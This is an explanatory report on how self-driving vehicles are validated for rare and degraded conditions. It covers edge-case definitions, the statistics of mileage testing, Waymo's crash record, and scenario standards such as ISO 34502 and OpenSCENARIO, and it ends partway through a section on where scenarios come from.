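# How self-driving vehicles are tested on rare and degraded conditions before they drive on public roads

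## What has to be validated, and what counts as an edge case

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do the whole job of driving without a person supervising it. By September 2026, Alphabet's Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Before a company sends out a car with nobody at the wheel, it has to show that the system can handle the conditions it will meet on the road. Some of these, such as a dead traffic signal or snow in a desert city, are so rare that ordinary test driving hardly ever includes them. Countries differ in how much of the evidence an authority must see before the car is sent out.

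Suppose a woman in a dark coat crosses an unlit road on a rainy night as a driverless car approaches at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). If the system takes half a second to react and the wet road allows braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres before it stops. With these illustrative figures, the developer has to know whether the sensors can detect her from more than 50 metres away, in that rain and with headlights reflecting off the asphalt. The developer also has to know how the software handles a faint, intermittent detection, what happens if a camera fails at that moment, and how often a fleet will encounter a pedestrian in these conditions.

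### The system and its task

An ADS works as a chain. Sensors (usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) take raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, planning software computes a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering and braking commands. An error early in the chain affects all the later steps. If perception software labels the woman a signpost, prediction software will treat her as stationary. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to find rare cases, sorts the cases along this chain, with perception on one side and prediction, planning and control on the other. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew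 that current vision software handles odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, fairly well. He thinks odd human behaviour is harder to handle.

The chain performs the dynamic driving task (DDT), the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides this task into six parts: steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination or route.

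SAE International, an engineers' standards body, also drew up the levels of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, driver assistance does part of the DDT while a human does the rest and supervises. At Levels 3 to 5, an ADS does all of it. A Level 3 system may still call on a human to take over, but a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. The level describes how the design divides the roles between human and system, so even an excellent Level 2 feature remains driver assistance. If driver assistance misses the woman in the rain, a human still has the duty to brake, so validation has to test the feature and the attentive human together. If the driver's seat is empty, the system has to respond correctly or have a fallback that does.

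A developer has to validate an ADS for normal driving only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the developer designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and light. Narrowing the ODD is often the cheapest safety measure. If a developer excludes rain at night, for example, the car no longer has to drive normally when it encounters a woman in a dark coat on a rainy night. But rain can start in the middle of a trip, so the system must still detect that it is leaving its ODD and bring the car to a safe stop.

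### Built as specified, safe in the world

Verification establishes that the developer built the system as specified, while validation establishes that the system is safe in the conditions where it will drive. A tester can verify a requirement that the car detect an adult at 60 metres on a wet, unlit road by measuring the detection distance. But the car can pass every such test and still hit a person pushing a bicycle if the specification never mentions one. The international standards body ISO (2022), in its standard ISO 21448, gives the example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. ISO describes validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria (the thresholds for tolerable risk) "with a sufficient level of confidence".

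Machine learning makes testing rely less on verification and more on validation. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a long-time researcher on self-driving safety, pointed out that learned software comes without requirements and that its training data is hard to validate. Developers train the software on labelled examples of pedestrians rather than specifying what a pedestrian looks like, so testers have little to verify it against.

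### Edge cases and their neighbours

Rahmani and colleagues found no agreed definition of an edge case, and the competing definitions would lead testers to look for different things. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, define an edge case as a situation that is rare, though common enough to cause problems for a full-sized fleet, and that needs specific design attention it has not yet received. They use "corner case" for a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A corner case is also an edge case only if the combination is rare and produces new behaviour in the system, so difficult conditions that the car handles without special design work do not count.

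BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines an edge case by one rare but plausible parameter value and a corner case by a combination of such values. A tester can apply these definitions without knowing anything about the car, but they can miss ordinary conditions that the car's software handles badly. Koopman, Kane and Black mention a light haze that no human driver would notice but that makes the perception software fail, and such a haze is not a rare value of any parameter. BSI's first version, from January 2020, did refer to challenges to the system's capabilities, but BSI dropped that wording within months.

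In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman goes to the other extreme and counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) likewise defines a corner case relative to the developer's collected data, so an example stops being a corner case once it is added to that data. Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with school buses. Tech Brew calls the buses too common to be edge cases, but they qualify under Koopman's later definition.

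For planning tests, the most useful definition lies between these. An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that the system may fail to handle. Rarity matters because road testing will probably not produce the case. A common situation that the system fails to handle is at least as dangerous, but ordinary driving should expose it fairly soon.

Several neighbouring terms describe something else:

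- A long-tail event is one of a very large number of kinds of event, each very unlikely. The term concerns frequency in the world, and the total can be alarming. If 10,000 kinds of event each turn up once in 100 million miles, a fleet meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average.
- An out-of-distribution input is data unlike the training data. Koopman's example is a system whose developer trained it on dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road lies far outside both groups, and a merely damp one falls in the gap between them.
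- A condition outside the ODD is one for which the developer did not design the system, whether it is rare or common.

Snow in Phoenix is a long-tail event, and an edge case for any system that it might cause to fail. The National Weather Service's *A History of Snowfall in Phoenix* lists seven measurable snowfalls at the city's official station between 1917 and 1990, none deeper than an inch. A developer can sensibly put snow in Phoenix outside the ODD, and then has to show only that the car detects the snow and stops somewhere safe. The low frequency is a little misleading, though, because when snow does fall, it falls on the whole fleet in the same hour. Koopman, Kane and Black cite blizzards among the events that undermine the usual statistical assumption that failures are independent.

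Whether snow in Phoenix is also out of distribution depends on where else the developer has collected data. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and the company is building one system for all its cities. Snowy roads are in distribution for that system, but snowy roads full of drivers who have never braked on snow may not be.

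It snows every winter in Minneapolis, so a service that put snow outside its ODD there would have to park its cars repeatedly. Snow therefore belongs on the ordinary test list, and the edge cases are rarer situations, such as a stop sign plastered white on a street that snowbanks have narrowed to one lane. For a system trained only in Phoenix and moved to Minneapolis unchanged, however, snow would be out of distribution on the first day of winter. It would also be an edge case by Koopman's later definition, although everyone in the city could have predicted it. Detroit will soon provide a real test, with cars better prepared than this hypothetical system. Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported the start of Waymo's fully driverless tests there in October. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes the coming winter as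 potentially one of the industry's toughest tests, for both Waymo and Tesla.

### When something breaks, and when nothing does

The car might hit the woman in the rain because a component failed, such as a camera cable that worked loose or a processor that reset itself. Preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics is called functional safety, and the ISO 26262 series of standards covers it. The car might also hit her with every component working as designed, because the design isn't good enough for a dark coat on a black road. ISO 21448 addresses harm from such shortcomings in the design, a field called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

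ISO 21448 describes how a vehicle can cause harm without a fault. A triggering condition, such as rain at night, activates an insufficiency in the design, which may be a gap in the specification or a performance limit such as a short detection range. The vehicle then behaves dangerously, and harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

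The two dangers call for different remedies. A second camera of the same type guards against the first one breaking, but the software vendor itemis explains that it is useless against a performance limit because both cameras have the same weakness. A different kind of sensor may help with that.

The boundary between faults and design insufficiencies is less clear than the existence of two standards suggests. ISO acknowledges that a design insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but it has a separate standard because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it. Ice over a lens is hard to classify because it blocks the camera's view as completely as a hardware failure would, though no electronics have failed. Testers should include it whichever standard it falls under.

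### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 divides scenarios, meaning described sequences of events on the road that someone can test, into four groups.

| Group | Example | What validation tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | An adult on a lit crossing on a dry night | Confirm the safe response, and confirm it again when the software changes |
| Known, hazardous | The dark coat in the rain, after tests have shown late braking | Reduce the risk through better sensing, lower speed or a narrower ODD, then show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
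| Unknown, hazardous | A combination that nobody has thought of and that the system would handle badly | Search for it, so that engineers can treat it as a known hazard, and estimate how much risk remains |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An oddity that nobody has listed and that the system would handle well | Nothing specific; the search will turn some of these up and add them to the known safe ones |

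The main difficulty is the unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, labels "Area 3". A developer can search for them with long drives and varied simulations, and can take some reassurance if new hazards turn up less and less often. Koopman, Kane and Black doubt that finding and fixing them one at a time achieves much if there are practically endless others. They also observe that, by their definition, an edge case stops being one once designers have identified and handled it. A checklist of edge cases is therefore mostly a list of former edge cases. It is useful, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence about Area 3. ISO added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release to the final 2022 standard, which makes sense if nobody can find every Area 3 scenario beforehand.

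### Three places to test

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) names three platforms for testing scenarios: simulators, proving grounds and public roads.

In a simulator, a developer can send the woman across the road ten thousand times, varying her pace, her coat and the rain, without endangering anyone. Waymo uses simulation to prepare for events such as the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. But the results are only reliable if the simulator reproduces conditions such as rain accurately. Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, developers would still have to decide which events to simulate, a limitation that Koopman, Kane and Black consider just as serious as inaccuracy.

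Tests on a closed track use real brakes and real water, with a dummy in place of a person. Testers can repeat a dangerous event under control, as Waymo does when it makes its cars lose traction on ice, and compare the outcome with the simulator's. But they can stage far fewer variations than in a simulator, and a person still has to think of each one. Koopman, Kane and Black even class staged track events as a form of simulation.

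In public road tests, a safety driver is ready to take over and the traffic is unscripted. Scenarios arise about as often as they would in the intended service, provided that the test routes, hours and weather match it. Road testing can therefore show how often things happen and reveal hazards that no one had imagined, but it is a poor way to study any particular rare event. The woman in the dark coat may not appear all year, and no tester could ethically ask a real person to play her part. If she does appear, a good safety driver will brake early, and then nobody knows for certain what the system would have done. The developer can replay the recorded approach in a simulator to find out, but the answer depends on the simulator's accuracy.

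## Why test mileage alone cannot settle rare events

If the woman in the dark coat does not appear in a year of test driving, the developer can drive more. How much more depends on what the developer wants to claim afterwards, and claims about deaths require more distance than any ordinary test fleet can cover.

### The distance a clean record needs

Suppose fatal crashes happen at a constant average rate of r per mile, each independent of the rest. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). A developer with n clean miles wants to rule out a true rate of r or worse. If the rate were r, a clean record of that length would be a piece of luck with probability e^(−rn), and at any higher rate it would be less likely still. Once that probability falls to 5%, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. For a general confidence level C, setting e^(−rn)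 equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than claimed, the car has to drive about three times the average distance between crashes at the claimed rate without crashing. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and found that 275 million miles without a death would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, complains that the study mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had used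 the same reasoning in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier.

A clean record over 275 million miles shows only that the car is no deadlier than the average human driver. Measuring its death rate, or showing that it is better than a human's, takes much longer:

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
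|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The estimate's relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an error of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which is the number expected over 8.8 billion miles. The 11 billion miles give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a 50% chance, 5 billion miles would be enough. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars.

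Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error hardly matters for a 20% improvement, because the 5 billion miles would still include about 43 deaths, but it is significant for a much safer car. If the car is 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than even a perfect record requires. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. That is much closer than 5 billion to what a large commercial fleet can drive, but still far more than a test fleet can.

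A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, instead suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. By the same formula, showing that a vehicle meets this criterion would take 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death, which is 34 years for 100 cars driving continuously. At 25 miles per hour, the criterion equals one death in 250 million miles, well under half the American rate, and the test would take 750 million miles. The footnote describes the figure as "indicative", and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change the figure.

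### The same claim for a rainy night

These distances apply to the average over all driving. Suppose night driving in heavy rain makes up 1% of travel. To show that the car is no deadlier on rainy nights than the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles on rainy nights without a death, and therefore 27.5 billion miles in total. Showing only that its death rate on those nights is no more than ten times the benchmark would still take 2.75 billion miles in total.

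The average can also hide a serious weakness. A car could be ten times as deadly as human drivers in heavy rain at night but match their death rate in all other conditions. If it drove 1% of its miles in heavy rain at night, its overall death rate would be only 9% higher than theirs. In a 275-million-mile test, it would drive 2.75 million miles in those conditions, with 0.3 expected deaths. It would have a 74% chance of completing those miles without a death, so a test without deaths there would not show that the car was safe.

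A developer could send the cars out only on wet nights, which would bring the total back to 275 million miles. But the fleet would have to find enough heavy rain to cover that distance, and dry days would remain untested. Sampling each class of scenario separately generalizes this idea.

### What the formula assumes

Zhao and colleagues describe mileage testing as random sampling, with each mile drawn from the mix of scenarios the car will meet in service. They warn that failures may not occur independently or at a constant rate, although these convenient assumptions can still be useful approximations. Departures from either assumption tend to weaken the evidence.

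Crashes are no longer independent when a whole fleet with the same software meets the same weather, as with snow in Phoenix. If a hundred cars each drive 100 miles through one storm, the developer gets 10,000 wet miles but data from only one storm. In a simple case where fatal crashes come in bursts of five on average, a fleet is much more likely to avoid them by luck, so the required distance without a fatal crash is five times as long, almost 1.4 billion miles instead of 275 million.

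The software also changes during the test. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list thread as Ladkin, points out that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars covers about 420,000 miles a week. If each weekly release invalidated all earlier evidence, a week without an event would support only a claim of less than one event per 140,000 miles. That assumption is too harsh, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, but someone has to justify how much of the old evidence still applies. Statistical models can extrapolate from a failure rate that falls as engineers fix bugs, but Zhao and colleagues say these models cannot be trusted in advance, especially for highly reliable software.

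The test roads also have to resemble the roads where the cars will be deployed. A million miles driven in sunshine don't show how a car handles rain. Koopman adds that the environment keeps changing, that human crash rates vary greatly with circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the target might be out of date by the end of a test lasting decades.

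The formula is still useful despite these objections. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends it as a best case: if the evidence would be too weak to support a claim even with nothing changing, the claim is certainly overoptimistic. The contributor thinks it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from careful design. Suppose they see a 90% chance that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that the two rates are equal. About 76 million miles without a death would then raise their confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 95%. Most of that final confidence comes from the initial 90%, which the engineers have to justify by some means other than driving.

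ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, makes the same statistical assumptions in its worked example for automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the example divides the distance people drive by the number of rear-end collisions they have. This average distance between collisions, with a safety margin, determines how rarely the system may brake for no reason, and so how far it must drive in testing. They found that this method yields impractical distances for higher levels of automation. They also reviewed the known ways to shorten the driving and concluded that all had gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

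### Events nobody has seen yet

The formula can put a limit on the rate of fatal crashes because testers know what to count. But a developer who wants to fix the causes has to find them first. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that fixing hazards one at a time may not work because the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that they are spread over a great many kinds, each extremely rare.

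A comparison shows how this happens. In one imaginary world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in a million miles. The other has the long tail from the earlier example, with 10,000 kinds that each turn up once in 100 million miles. At the start a fleet cannot tell the two apart, because in both it meets a surprise every 10,000 miles. Now suppose it drives 10 million miles and its engineers permanently fix every kind of surprise as soon as it appears:

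- With 100 kinds, the fleet has almost certainly met them all. The expected rate of new surprises has fallen to one in 220 million miles.
- With 10,000 kinds, the engineers have fixed about 950, a heroic effort, and the fleet still meets something new every 11,000 miles.

Nobody has established how much of the risk in real driving comes from rare events, but there are reasons to worry that the share is large. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the long-tail problem to the rarity of dangerous events and the huge number of variables that describe a driving scene. Ordinary software can also have a long tail of rare faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these makes almost no difference to safety, so mileage testing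 has an advantage here because it tends to find the frequent bugs first.

A developer can estimate which world the fleet is in by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. Good and Turing worked out this method while trying to break the Enigma cipher. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains that the total probability of everything unseen is proportional to this count. The estimate is the count divided by the total number of events, including repeats. In the second world above, 10 million miles produce about 1,000 surprises, and about 905 kinds appear just once. The method therefore estimates a 90.5% chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet seen, which is correct. In the first world, practically no kinds would appear just once, so the estimate would be close to zero.

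*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that appear in the data but have too few examples to support a reliable system. This is closer to what a developer needs, because handling a condition once is little evidence that a system will handle it reliably. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test and fail an easier one.

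However, the estimate depends on which events someone decides to count as the same kind. If the categories are fine enough, every event is a one-off and the estimated unseen share is 100%. The estimate also gives the probability of meeting something new, but not whether it will be dangerous. And as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, a case can be rare at the level of pixels, and an engineer reading the log may then see nothing unusual.

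### What the driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the successor to that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. This is a great deal of evidence about the more common kinds of harm.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles in the same areas. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The counts below are calculated from the company's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

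| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

An error in the benchmark is unlikely to be large enough to reverse these results. The injury benchmark, for instance, includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the expected number of crashes would drop to about 700, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer. The comparison for serious injuries has no such correction, but Waymo's count of three may be too low because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report.

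An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The reductions are also uneven in the newer data, with injury crashes down 96% at intersections but rear-end injury crashes down only 48%.

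*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) took the sceptical position in January. That position is now difficult to defend for injury crashes on the surface streets of these five areas, but it remains correct for deaths. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely give 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, and the national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads.

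Safety in rare weather is also still unsettled. Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers snow. If heavy rain at night made up 1% of the driving, Waymo would have driven 2.7 million miles in it. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about ten injury crashes but only 0.6 serious ones. Researchers could therefore learn something from the record about injuries on rainy nights, but almost nothing about serious injuries. A fair comparison of all injuries would also require data on how far people drive in heavy rain at night, and Waymo names the lack of such data as the usual obstacle. It cannot yet adjust the benchmark even for time of day.

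The figures also combine many software releases, so they show that Waymo's programme as a whole has prevented injuries, but not that the current release is safe.

### Why the record comes too late

Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could justify putting the cars on the road for the public. The fleet data exist because companies and regulators had already agreed to do that. In the mailing-list thread, Les quotes an earlier message that distinguishes arguing that a vehicle is safe enough to allow on a large scale from judging one that has already driven on a large scale for some time. Waymo makes the same distinction. It decides whether a release is ready through a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, and separately uses the crash record to check its methods after deployment.

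A good record can still support a later decision, such as opening in another city, to the extent that the new streets, weather and software resemble the old ones. It helps another company much less, because that company has a different system and must start from its own evidence.

Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies as an intermediate step, with regulations that adapt to the results. The expected number of deaths in a million-mile pilot is 0.01 if the car is exactly as safe as the average human driver, and 0.1 if it is ten times as deadly. The public risk is small in both cases, but the pilot's death count would hardly help distinguish the two cars, because the safer one would finish without a death 99% of the time and the deadlier one 90% of the time.

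## What a scenario is, and the standards that specify one

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a dangerous event in advance and then stage or simulate it, rather than leaving what the car meets to chance, as in mileage testing. The description must be precise enough for a second laboratory to repeat the test, and an authority must know what its terms mean to judge the result. Engineers have therefore spent much of the past decade agreeing on terms, levels of detail and file formats.

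In one example, a car with an ADS is driving on a wet motorway at dusk. Roadworks have slowed the right-hand lane to a crawl, and a van pulls out of the queue into the car's path.

### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and road users' positions at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) takes both definitions from earlier work, which also defines a "situation" as everything that matters for one road user's next decision, given that road user's goals. For example, a van driver's impatience is part of the situation but not the scene.

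*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. For example, "a van pulls out 30 metres ahead" is a scenario. It becomes a test case when someone adds criteria, such as whether stopping ten centimetres short of the van's bumper counts as a pass. Without agreed criteria, two companies could run the same scenario and get the same result, but one could report a pass and the other a fail.

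### Three levels of detail and six layers

The usual levels of detail come from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, who started from a practical conflict. Experts who meet to discuss hazards need sentences, while a simulator needs numbers in a file. Engineers who write requirements need ranges of values, but a test run needs a single value for everything. They proposed three levels:

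- A functional scenario describes the event in words from an agreed vocabulary, such as "a van cuts in from a slower lane".
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. It can also include the probability of each value and conditions that link the values.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Testers can run only this kind.

To avoid forgetting the street lamps or the weather, engineers also sort the contents of a scenario into layers. The German research project PEGASUS used a model with six layers for motorways, which Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, revised for city streets. They compare it to a board game. The first three layers make up the board, the fourth holds the pieces, and the last two hover above and affect everything below.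 With illustrative figures, the cut-in looks like this:

| Layer | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Straight two-lane motorway | Lanes 3.5 to 3.75 m wide | 3.6 m |
| 2. Roadside structures | Guardrail, no street lamps | Guardrail 0.5 to 2 m from the road | 1 m |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks close the right lane ahead | Closure 200 to 500 m ahead | 300 m |
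| 4. Moving objects | Van leaves the queue in front of a faster car | Car at 70 to 120 km/h; van at 20 to 90 km/h and slower than the car; gap of 10 to 100 m | 100 km/h; 40 km/h; 30 m |
| 5. Environment | Dusk, wet road | Light of 3 to 400 lux; water 0.1 to 1 mm deep | 10 lux; 0.5 mm |
| 6. Digital information | Electronic speed-limit sign | Limit of 80 to 120 km/h | 100 km/h |

PEGASUS had put signs and lane markings in Layer 2, as infrastructure. Scholtes and colleagues moved them to Layer 1 and left Layer 2 for buildings, guardrails, trees and lamps. They complain that earlier publications had moved items between layers so often that the model had become ambiguous, and they spend much of their paper deciding where awkward cases belong. A traffic light's post belongs to Layer 1 and its colour to Layer 6. A tree is in Layer 2 while it stands, Layer 4 while it falls and Layer 3 once it lies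 across the road. Lane markings that snow hides for the whole scenario go in Layer 3, but markings that gradually disappear go in Layer 4. These rules are pedantic but useful, because a tester can keep one road and change only the weather, and two teams will file the same event in the same layer.

The model describes only the physical surroundings, not what any road user perceives. Layer 5 includes low sun, but the model leaves out the glare in a particular camera. Scholtes and colleagues point out that a tester can use the positions in the model to work out who is hidden from whom. A tester could not use the model to tell that the car has ice on its lens.

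A logical scenario that allows a gap of 10 to 100 metres contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, because the gap can take any value in that range. Menzel and colleagues mention established ways to pick representative and boundary values, but add that these do not determine a meaningful test coverage. The word "concrete" is also ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix attributes, such as the van's speed, from scenarios that fix trajectories. Testers cannot fix the trajectory of the car under test, because its behaviour is what they want to find out. If the van pulls out whenever the gap shrinks to 30 metres, a car that has already slowed for the queue faces a gentler cut-in than one that has not. The car deserves credit for slowing early, but the tester has to record the closing speed to know how severe the cut-in was.

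### What the standards ask for

ISO's 34500 series covers test scenarios for automated driving in five standards:

| Standard | First edition | What a developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | 2022 | Uses common definitions of terms such as "scenario" |
| ISO 34502 | 2022 | Follows a process from safety objectives, through critical scenarios, to a safety evaluation |
| ISO 34503 | 2023 | Describes the ODD with a structured list of conditions |
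| ISO 34504 | 2024 | Labels scenarios with standard tags, so that others can sort and search them |
| ISO 34505 | 2025 | Evaluates and ranks scenarios, and extends them into test cases |

The central one is ISO 34502, which ISO (2022) restricts to limited-access highways. It therefore fits the van but not a pedestrian on an ordinary city street. ISO still lists the first edition. A critical scenario, in this standard, is one with at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. The annexes sort such scenarios into three groups, according to which part of driving the disturbance affects:

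- In traffic-related scenarios, other road users move in a way that leaves the car little time or room. The van does this when it pulls out.
- Perception-related scenarios give the sensors a poor picture, for example because of dusk or of spray from the wet road.
- Vehicle-control scenarios affect how the car responds to its brakes and steering. Water on the road does this, and so can a crosswind.

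The split is based on the physics of driving rather than a catalogue of past events. There are countless possible cut-ins, but a vehicle can enter a lane from only a limited number of directions, and light or water can disturb a given sensor in only a limited number of ways. But the cut-in at dusk belongs to all three groups. If poor light delays detection of the van by half a second at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car loses 8 of the 30 metres, and it then needs extra distance to brake because the road is wet. The car might have passed a test of each disturbance alone, so a developer who works through the groups separately still has to test combinations.

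ISO 34505 covers turning a scenario into a test (ISO, 2025). It requires each test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. It also requires testers to compare the specified test with the one they ran. On a wet track, for example, a van that should have pulled out at 30 metres may do so at 27.

Several published taxonomies give developers a vocabulary for describing an ODD. BSI's PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 share the main headings of scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. A lexicon from an SAE industry consortium adds others, including road surface and connectivity. Even with a common vocabulary, the words in an ODD may not match the numbers engineers use. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies this mismatch as a major source of gaps in specifications. If the ODD includes "light rain" but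 the engineers have worked to a limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour, nobody has specified what the car does at 3 millimetres an hour, which most people would still call light.

Testers write the scenario for the simulator in a file. ASAM, an industry association, maintains the OpenDRIVE standard for describing the road and the OpenSCENARIO standard for describing what happens on it. An OpenSCENARIO file consists largely of triggers and actions, such as a van changing lanes over three seconds when the gap falls to 30 metres. OpenSCENARIO has two branches, an XML format best suited to concrete scenarios and a programming language that can also express more abstract ones. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) used ASAM's formats for concrete scenarios extracted from recordings of German motorways, so that other laboratories could run them.

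All of these standards are voluntary. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) mention PAS 1883, ISO 34503 and ASAM's OpenODD as examples in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the European Commission's guide to its rules for driverless vehicles, but stress that standards the regulation does not cite are not binding. The regulation does cite UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and takes its parameters for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways from it. In June 2026 WP.29 (2026), the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation 185, a wider regulation on automated driving systems. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, by WP.29's working party GRVA, covers nominal, critical and failure situations, the same three categories as EU law.

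### Where scenarios come from

A developer can follow all of these standards and still choose the wrong events. Ciuffo and colleagues state that their guide contains no method for turning generated scenarios into a concrete catalogue. Developers draw on four main sources, and each leaves out something different.

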